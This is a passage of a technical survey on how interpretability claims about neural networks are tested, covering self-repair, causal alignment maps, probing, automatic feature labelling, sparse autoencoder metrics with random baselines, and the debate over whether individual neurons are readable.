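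This behaviour is known as self-repair, and McGrath and colleagues named it the hydra effect in 2023. As Makelov and colleagues describe that work, replacing whole components in large language models can miss important ones because backup components become active. The circuit for the John and Mary task includes backup name mover heads, which do much the same job as the main name movers. Self-repair is harder to detect than ordinary redundancy because the backup contributes little in a normal run, so recording the model's usual activity won't reveal it.

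A researcher can prevent this compensation by changing only the direct connection from the first head to the output. Later heads still receive the first head's original output, so they do not compensate, and the logit difference in the example falls by the full 3. Removing both heads together would also reveal the dependence, but the researcher has to know which backup to remove. The direct test misses any influence the first head has through later components, so comparing the direct effect with the total effect is more informative than measuring either alone. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation.

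### An alignment map that does the work itself

DAS looks for a variable in a rotated copy of the activation, so it can find only variables that occupy linear subspaces, a restriction that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof's main technical assumptions are that, at every layer, different inputs have different activations and each possible output has some activation that leads to it.

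These two assumptions explain most of the result. If every input has its own activation, the map can use the activation to determine the input and the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can select an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map is in effect a lookup table, and it would succeed however the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting.

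The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, so the researchers also tried to train one. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a small reversible neural network and applied it to Pythia language models on the John and Mary task. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With the flexible map, IIA reached 100 percent even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. A random network's activations still contain the names in scrambled form, so the map can recover them and compute their order itself.

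The maps also worked on new sentences, so ordinary test data didn't expose the problem. But they failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training data. A fair test of an alignment map should therefore use new vocabulary as well as new sentences.

In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy as it learned the task, although IIA was sometimes higher. With a flexible map, IIA was almost perfect throughout training, even before the model could do the task. But on a task about whether pairs of objects match, IIA for an algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, including the flexible one. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible map was still too small.

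Restricting maps to linear functions avoids the theorem, but it assumes that the model stores each variable in a linear subspace. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, p and q, each either 1 or −1, and the variable is whether they match. No direction in the activation encodes this variable. A non-linear map can convert (p, q) into (pq, q) by doing the multiplication itself. Swapping the value of pq then changes whether p and q match without changing q. With a linear map, we would find no such variable. That conclusion is correct if the network hasn't yet compared p and q, but wrong if the network stores the result of the comparison this way.

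The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that a linear map can miss variables that the network computes, while a flexible one can supply variables that the network never computed. They lean towards the linear results in their own experiments but say that they can't justify this formally. They advise choosing the type of map case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

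### Many interpretations with a perfect score

Even without flexible maps, more than one interpretation may get a perfect score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first searched for circuits by testing every subset of neurons and connections with the rest deleted, and kept the subsets that still computed XOR without error. They then looked for logic gates that were consistent with each neuron's activations. For example, a neuron might have the value 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. This neuron is an OR gate if we treat 1 and 2 as true, but an AND gate if we treat only 2 as true. The search found 85 perfect circuits with an average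 of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked from algorithms to neurons. A network of this depth could compute XOR by any of 56 formulas built from AND, OR and negation. They tested two of these formulas by looking for groups of neurons that gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. Both formulas fitted the same network, with 159 perfect alignments in total.

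As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four functions.

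The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, since two circuits can differ by a single unnecessary connection. But that doesn't explain why two different algorithms both achieved an IIA of 1. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It is less certain how much of this applies to language models, which are far larger, learn many tasks at once, and can't be searched exhaustively.

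Méloux and colleagues consider whether the choice between interpretations matters if they all predict equally well. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could likewise use whichever interpretation is most convenient. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the dispute over the MLP direction in GPT-2 is partly about goals, because a direction can be useful for control without describing the model's usual mechanism.

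This is convincing when the interpretations agree on every input and intervention of interest, but researchers usually know only that they agree on the ones tested. If one interpretation places a variable in the first hidden layer and another in the second, they may lead to different predictions about the effect of retraining or damaging one of those layers. Such differences matter to an auditor who wants to know how a model will behave in a new situation. Preferring the simplest interpretation helps only a little, since a completely different algorithm may need just one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues favour stricter tests, such as requiring an interpretation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and checking each interpretation against several criteria.

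### What each kind of evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) organises interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks causal questions on three rungs, from observations to interventions to counterfactuals. Evidence from a lower rung can't settle a question on a higher one without further assumptions.

If a probe can read the order of the names from GPT-2's residual stream, that observation supports only a claim about correlation. Swapping the learned direction changed the answer in 74.8 percent of cases. This evidence comes from an intervention, so it supports a claim about the average effect of that edit on those prompts.

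A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case, for example what the model would have answered to this prompt if it had represented the names in the opposite order. Rerunning the prompt with an edited activation is easy, but it is hard to know whether the edited activation is the one the model would have had. For name order, a researcher can check by reversing the names in the prompt and comparing the resulting activation with the edited one. This check is much harder for a question such as whether a model would have stopped an attack if it had represented its target as real, because rewriting the prompt to make the target seem real also changes other things.

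## Probes, label scores and agreement with human concepts

An intervention can show that a direction affects the output without showing what the direction stands for. Researchers test whether an interpretation is meaningful by comparing activations with concepts people have already specified through labels, descriptions or annotated images.

### What a probe's accuracy measures

To train the probe for grammatical number described earlier, a researcher adjusts its weights w and constant c so that, for an activation x,

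p(plural) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + c)))

is close to 1 for plurals and close to 0 for singulars. Training minimises the average of −log p(correct label). The score is the share of new sentences that the probe classifies correctly.

As with linear predictivity, a probe's perfect fit to its training data means little when each activation has thousands of numbers. The frequency of the most common label is also an important baseline for accuracy, because a probe that always outputs "singular" is 90 percent accurate if 90 percent of the sentences are singular.

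Even on new sentences, a probe's accuracy depends on both what the activations contain and what the probe has learned. Suppose the activations identify each word but contain nothing about grammar. A flexible probe could memorise that "keys" is plural and "cabinet" is singular, then do well on any new sentence with the same words.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, which they called a control task. They gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could predict the labels only by memorising them. They then calculated

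selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two labels are equally common, and 80 percent of the test words also occurred in training. A probe that memorises every word scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90 percent on the control task. If it scores 95 percent on the real task, its selectivity is 5 points. A simpler probe might score 93 percent on the real task and 60 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 33 points. The simpler probe's result is much better evidence that the activations themselves separate singular from plural.

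Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model, were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but much more selective on the second.

Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 against preferring simple probes. They said that researchers who want to estimate how much information an activation contains should use the most accurate probe available. This is correct, but it makes the question less interesting, because the input sentence already contains all the information about its own grammar. An interpretation usually makes the further claim that the model has made a property easy to extract.

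Description length, which Voita and Titov proposed as a probing score in 2020, measures this ease directly. Suppose a sender transmits 1,000 binary labels to a receiver who already has the activations. Before the probe has learned anything, each label takes one bit. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and each later label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it. If a probe on layer A is at chance for the first 100 labels and then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If a probe on layer B needs 500 labels to reach the same point, its total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the property is easier to learn from layer A's activations.

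Neither remedy deals with correlated properties. If plural sentences in the data also tend to be longer, a probe for plurality can be accurate, selective and quick to learn even if it relies on sentence length.

Sparse probing restricts the probe to a few units, usually neurons or SAE features. The researcher picks the k units whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a given property, then trains a classifier on those k units' activations alone. A high score with k = 1 means that a single unit detects the property well.

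Comparing a probe's accuracy at different values of k can reveal that the SAE has split a concept across several features. Suppose five features are each active on a different fifth of the French texts and on nothing else, and half of the test texts are French. With k = 1, the probe detects 20 percent of the French texts and correctly rejects all the others, so its accuracy is 60 percent. With k = 5, its accuracy is 100 percent. But a perfect score at k = 1 doesn't show that the feature means "French". If the test texts are all French or English, a feature for Romance languages would also score 100 percent.

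### Scoring a written label

Sparse probing starts with a concept and looks for a feature. Automatic labelling starts with a feature and looks for a concept:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model some of the passages that activate it, and ask for a short label.
3. Give another language model the label and some new passages, and ask it to predict the feature's activity.
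4. Compare the predictions with the real activity.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used this procedure in 2023 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Their method, simulation scoring, predicts a neuron's activity on each token and correlates the predictions with the real activity. For example, if the real activity on five tokens is 0, 0, 10, 0 and 5, and the predictions are 0, 0, 5, 0 and 5, the correlation is 0.92.

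In detection scoring, which Paulo and colleagues introduced in 2024, a judge uses the feature's label to predict whether each passage activates the feature. This takes less compute because the judge gives one answer per passage instead of one per token, but it doesn't test whether the label identifies the right words. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

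The choice of test passages can determine a label's score. Suppose a feature is active on numbered lists of all kinds, and its strongest 10 percent of activations are on lists in legal contracts. A label writer who sees only the strongest examples will probably write "contracts". If the test mixes the strongest examples with random text, this label can score 100 percent. If the test instead draws evenly from all the passages that activate the feature, the label matches only 10 percent of them, and accuracy on a balanced test falls to 55 percent.

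A label's score also depends on which inactive passages are included. Random text rarely resembles a contract, so a much broader label, such as "formal documents", could still score well. Including tax forms and court rulings would lower its score. If the feature responds to the word "shall" rather than to contracts, only contracts without "shall", or other texts with it, would reveal the difference. High scores also need a baseline, because features from a transformer with random weights can score highly too.

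In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire apply more demanding versions of these tests to neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which a judge model then used in several ways. The judge was 95 percent accurate at predicting whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is the easy case.

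Their simulation test measures an effect on the model instead of a correlation. The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted the activity that the judge had predicted from the neuron's description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73 percent of the reversible damage. This measure is more useful than correlation because it gives the most weight to the errors that most affect the model's predictions. The judge could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, though a description covering only one of a neuron's triggers could pass the same test.

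Even a high score on the simulation test is weak evidence that a description captures what a neuron does. The judge predicts when the neuron fires but not what it adds to the output, which the neuron's own weights determine. The description of the "John" neuron from the opening section left out the name, yet it could in principle have received a perfect score. To test a feature's effect on the output, Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring, which strengthens the feature while the model writes and checks whether a judge finds the label more probable given the resulting text.

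### Matching features to annotated concepts

Both steps of automatic labelling rely on a language model's judgement. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, avoid this by using images that people have already annotated. One collection has photographs of birds labelled with traits such as breast colour or pattern, and the other has everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. The researchers trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and looked for features that were active on the images with each label.

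They measure the match by the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is an image where the concept is present and the feature is active. Suppose 100 photographs show a spotted breast. Feature A is active on 50 of them and on no others, so its F1 is 100/150, or 0.67. Feature B is active on 40 of the remaining 50 and on 10 photographs without spots. If activity in either feature counts as a detection, there are 90 hits, 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and F1 rises to 0.90.

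Klotz and colleagues build such groups one feature at a time, using up to three features per concept in their main tests. After choosing a feature, they set aside the images it covers and look for the feature that best matches the rest. They stop when adding another feature no longer improves F1. These groups consistently matched the labels better than single features did.

The rule works when different features cover different cases of a concept, but not when the concept requires two features at once. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly, which an SAE might represent with one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Counting either feature as a detection would mislabel striped wings and plain bellies as striped bellies.

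A larger SAE has more features, so it will match more labels by chance. The researchers therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE with random weights when they compare SAEs of different sizes.

A feature could still match "spotted breast" because birds with spots often sit in front of leaves. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern, while keeping the bird's pose and the background the same. In the everyday scenes, they removed one kind of object. They then calculated what they call the TAPAScore:

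TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change in the features matched to the attribute the edit adds, counting 1 when a feature switches on and −1 when it switches off. Δ_rem is the same average for the attribute the edit removes. Suppose that in 100 pairs of images, the features for "spotted" switch on 40 times and off 5 times, while those for "solid" switch off 30 times and on 5 times. Then Δ_add is 0.35 and Δ_rem is −0.25, so the score is Δ_add − Δ_rem = 0.60. The maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where the edits only remove things.

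The study then compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations, using CLIP. A useful measure of meaning should be much lower for the untrained SAE and the random activations.

| Score | What it measures | Untrained SAE, compared with trained | Random activations, compared with trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Overlap between features and concept labels | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
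| TAPAScore | Response to an edit of one attribute | Near zero | Near zero |
| MonoSemanticity score | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | Little different | Little different |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | How well features predict attributes | Little different for birds, lower for scenes | Little different for birds, lower for scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether images keep the same near neighbours | Higher | Lower |

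CKNNA, the nearest-neighbour variant of CKA, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. This is probably because multiplying activations by random weights tends to keep nearby inputs close together, so an SAE can preserve neighbours without learning anything. Training fits the features to recurring patterns, which may disturb some of those neighbourhoods. How well an SAE preserves geometry is therefore a poor measure of how well its features match concepts, at least in this setting.

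The comparison puts the two monosemanticity scores at some disadvantage, because they were designed for individual features and Klotz and colleagues averaged them over whole SAEs. The comparison also used only one type of untrained SAE.

A higher matching score didn't always come with a better response to edits. In one type of SAE trained on the birds, the matching score rose as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs, the two scores correlated positively for birds, but for scenes the correlation was near zero or negative. Klotz and colleagues recommend using both scores and choosing a dictionary of moderate size.

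Every SAE also scored well below a set of probes trained on the same labels, so much of the information was present in the activations but not in any small group of features. The score only covers concepts that the annotators listed, so a feature for a bird's posture would not raise it if nobody had labelled posture. The edits change the image rather than the model's activations, so they test what a feature responds to but not whether the model uses it.

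### Whether a model's own neurons are readable

None of these scores settles which parts of a network to interpret. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to fire on several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this property from superposition, one proposed explanation for it, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads them over overlapping combinations of neurons.

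In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. He had helped find some of the best-known polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now attributes this apparent mixing of concepts mostly to problems with the model's architecture and to weak tools. He reports that with architectural improvements but no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

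For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. These treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The OpenAI labelling project, which he started, had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria all differ, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure how much more interpretable neurons have become.

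Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and on steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then expanded to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". He calls this pattern recursive generalization and regards the things such a neuron detects as extensions of a single function.

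That explanation may be right, but it makes the claim harder to test, because people are good at finding links between things after the fact. To get a null baseline, a researcher could mix passages that activate two different neurons and measure how often the same judges decide that the mixture has one main job. If they often did, the 90 percent figure would mean much less.

The Goodfire paper by Tigges and colleagues gives the idea stronger support by testing predictions from written descriptions. It also examines what each neuron does in the model's circuits, and reports that most neurons have either one role or one that greatly outweighs the others. The descriptions are most accurate for strong activations, so how well they explain a neuron depends largely on whether its weak activations matter. The researchers tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router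 sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 open models, keeping the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply also points out that the Goodfire test left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons.

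These results are consistent with the claim that individual neurons are readable, and inneratom-ai has not yet published a planned test of the 90 percent figure. But even if every neuron had an accurate label, explaining one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model could require combining hundreds of thousands of labels.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern, that neurons may be readable only on familiar kinds of text. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that a description should be more informative about the model's behaviour than simply reading the prompt. This is a fair demand, given that people want interpretability most for situations where a model behaves unexpectedly.

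Other researchers doubted how much had changed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) also reports his view that the work stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

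Work at Anthropic partly supports the essay. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. This is narrower than the claim that each neuron has a single function, since a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

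Readable neurons are not necessarily the best detectors. When Shone and Dunlap used neurons to find harmful text, the neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

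## Testing the metrics with random baselines and known answers

The concept-annotation study compared trained SAEs with an untrained one to find out which scores were informative. Researchers can test any metric this way. If a meaningless interpretation scores as high as a real one, a high score doesn't show that an interpretation is real.

Suppose half of all SAE features are meaningful, and 90 percent of the meaningful ones get a label score above 0.8. If 80 percent of the meaningless features also score above 0.8, a high score raises the probability that a feature is meaningful from 50 to only 53 percent. If only 5 percent of the meaningless features score that high, the probability rises to 95 percent. Telling these two cases apart requires scoring meaningless features as well as meaningful ones.

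Researchers can also test a metric on activations they build from chosen features. They train SAEs on these activations and check whether the metric gives the highest scores to the SAEs that found those features.

### Models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original weights. In another, they kept the learned vectors for each token and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model new random noise in place of each token's vector, so that a token never had the same vector twice.

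They had a language model label 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with highlighted tokens. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random weights. The gap in label scores was wider in the smaller models, and a 2023 study of one-layer transformers found that label scores separated trained from random weights. The problem isn't universal, but it seems to get worse with size. Loss recovered was uninformative because a random model predicts the next token very badly with or without an SAE.

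One measure did separate the models. For each feature, the researchers took its strongest examples and calculated the share p of its total activation that fell on each distinct token. The entropy of these shares is

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. One feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes.

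Only trained models had features with both high entropy and high label scores, so using both measures is more informative than using either alone. High entropy isn't enough by itself, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random weights preserve structure already in the text. Most words and topics are absent from any given passage, so we can write a token's vector as x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is nearly all zeros. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE can still find the same features. A real layer also contains non-linear steps, but in small experiments random MLPs preserved this kind of structure and sometimes seemed to add to it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or adding structure matters more in transformers.

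On this account, "trainers" is an accurate label, but its high score isn't evidence that the model learned anything. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores can't show whether SAEs find more in trained models.

### Planted features that SAEs miss

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation combined about 20 of these features at varying strengths. The researchers gave every SAE a dictionary of 3,200 directions and set it to use 20 at a time, matching numbers that nobody knows for a real model.

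The comparison covered four sparse autoencoder designs. TopK keeps the k strongest features for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some activations can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries.

When all the planted features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

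In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

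The artificial activations may be harder to separate into features than real ones. They have one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the SAEs compared on a real model mostly used one for every 14. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, so the task is possible.

### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the correct features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with baselines that had random parts. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary directions. The three baselines were:

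- Frozen Decoder, which keeps the directions at random values while the encoder learns;
- Soft-Frozen Decoder, which lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher;
- Frozen Encoder, which keeps the encoder's weights random while the activation thresholds and the directions learn.

The soft version came from observing ordinary training. In one SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 percent of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, yet most directions were still close to where they started.

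In the paper's main comparison, the metrics seem to barely distinguish the baselines from trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 on labels against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (RAVEL's Disentangle score). Some of the baselines' features also had sensible labels, such as expressions about future events and deadlines.

However, the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each using about 160 features at a time:

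| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every metric. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on one-feature probing in 21 of them and on causal editing in 20.

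Some of the closest matches between trained SAEs and baselines on causal editing also mean little, because editing barely worked with either. At a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. An intervention that does nothing scores 0.5.

### Whether a partly frozen SAE is a fair baseline

A null baseline should contain nothing for a metric to detect, but each of these SAEs has some trained parts. Whether this affects a metric's result depends on which parts the metric uses.

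Label scores and sparse probing depend only on when features are active, so they cannot detect wrong directions. In the Frozen Decoder SAE, the encoder is trained, so its features could detect real concepts even though their directions are random. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, demonstrates the problem by shuffling the directions of a trained SAE. Each feature is then active on the same text as before but has another feature's direction. Chanin also tests a fully random SAE with the same average number of active features.

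| SAE | Probing, 3 datasets | Probing, 113 datasets | Label score | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Trained, directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling left the probing and label scores almost unchanged, so these metrics can't detect wrong directions. Frozen Decoder's good results are therefore weak evidence that the metrics give meaningless features high scores. Frozen Encoder is a better test, because random weights largely determine when its features are active. Label scores evidently distinguish it from the trained SAE, since only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

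The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. But a direction can stay within its range and still move a long way towards a real feature:

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

Here r is the random starting direction and u is any perpendicular direction of length one. The new direction w has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with u. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

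This freedom appears to matter for causal editing. With the limit raised to 0.95, a direction can still have a similarity of 0.31 with u, and the editing score falls only from 0.73 to 0.68. Fixing the directions completely lowers the score to about 0.55. The RAVEL test also involves learning which features to swap, so some of an SAE's success may come from this selection.

These baselines still help identify which parts of an SAE a metric depends on. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap for each metric. They present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general.

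They go too far, though, in suggesting that TopK's success with planted features was an artefact of the artificial data. Their evidence is that TopK scored about the same as its baselines on Gemma, but this doesn't show that it missed the right features if the metrics can't be used to confirm that an SAE has found them.

### The minimum reliable difference

Researchers usually compare SAE designs with SAEBench, a standard suite of tests. Chanin audited six of its metrics, partly by running each one five times on the same SAE from Gemma 2 2B. The SAE never changed, so any variation in the scores came from the metric, for instance from its choice of examples or features.

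Two of the metrics measure the effect of setting some features to zero. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained to recognise doctors from biographies in which all the doctors are men. The researchers zero the N features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several professions. The researchers zero the N features that most affect one probe and measure how much more this lowers its accuracy than that of the other probes.

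| Metric | Average | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

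The last column gives the gap that two SAEs need, with one run each, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If repeated scores for each SAE have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. For a test at the 95 percent level, we multiply this by 2.78, a figure that allows for the uncertainty of estimating s from only five runs:

minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

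Suppose SAE A scores 0.800 on the 113-dataset test and SAE B scores 0.805. The gap of 0.005 is below the 0.008 threshold, so we shouldn't conclude that B is better. If B scored 0.812, the gap of 0.012 would be large enough. With SCR at N = 500, scores of 0.35 and 0.42 are too close to tell which SAE is better. The 0.03 gap between trained SAEs and the best frozen baseline on one-feature probing would also be too small to distinguish from noise if it came from single runs.

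The threshold varies between SAEs, and it accounts only for noise in the metric. A gap above it suggests that two particular SAEs differ, but retraining the same design from another random start could produce a similar gap. To measure this, Chanin trained four closely related variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. The differences between variants stood out from the noise on only seven of 34 scores, counting different settings of the same metric separately. Four of the seven were reconstruction scores, and the others were causal editing and two settings of the 113-dataset test. On several of the other scores, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

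### The two metrics that failed

Chanin also recorded scores throughout the training of four quite different SAEs. Reconstruction improved steadily, but SCR and TPP at N = 500 got worse, so by those two metrics a barely trained SAE is better than a finished one. TPP declined for all four SAEs at every setting from N = 50 upwards. SCR declined for two of them even at its standard setting of N = 10.

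These declines could in principle reflect a real drawback of training. To check, Chanin used artificial activations from the benchmark introduced in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The activations are built from 16,384 planted features, some far more common than others. Many of the features form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and measured how closely their directions matched the planted ones. The audit also included a perfect SAE, built from the 4,096 most common planted features and their exact activity.

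A good metric should give higher scores to SAEs that match the planted features better. The table shows the rank correlation for tasks about features that the SAEs had room to learn:

| Metric | Correlation with match to planted features |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 features | 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the task |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 |

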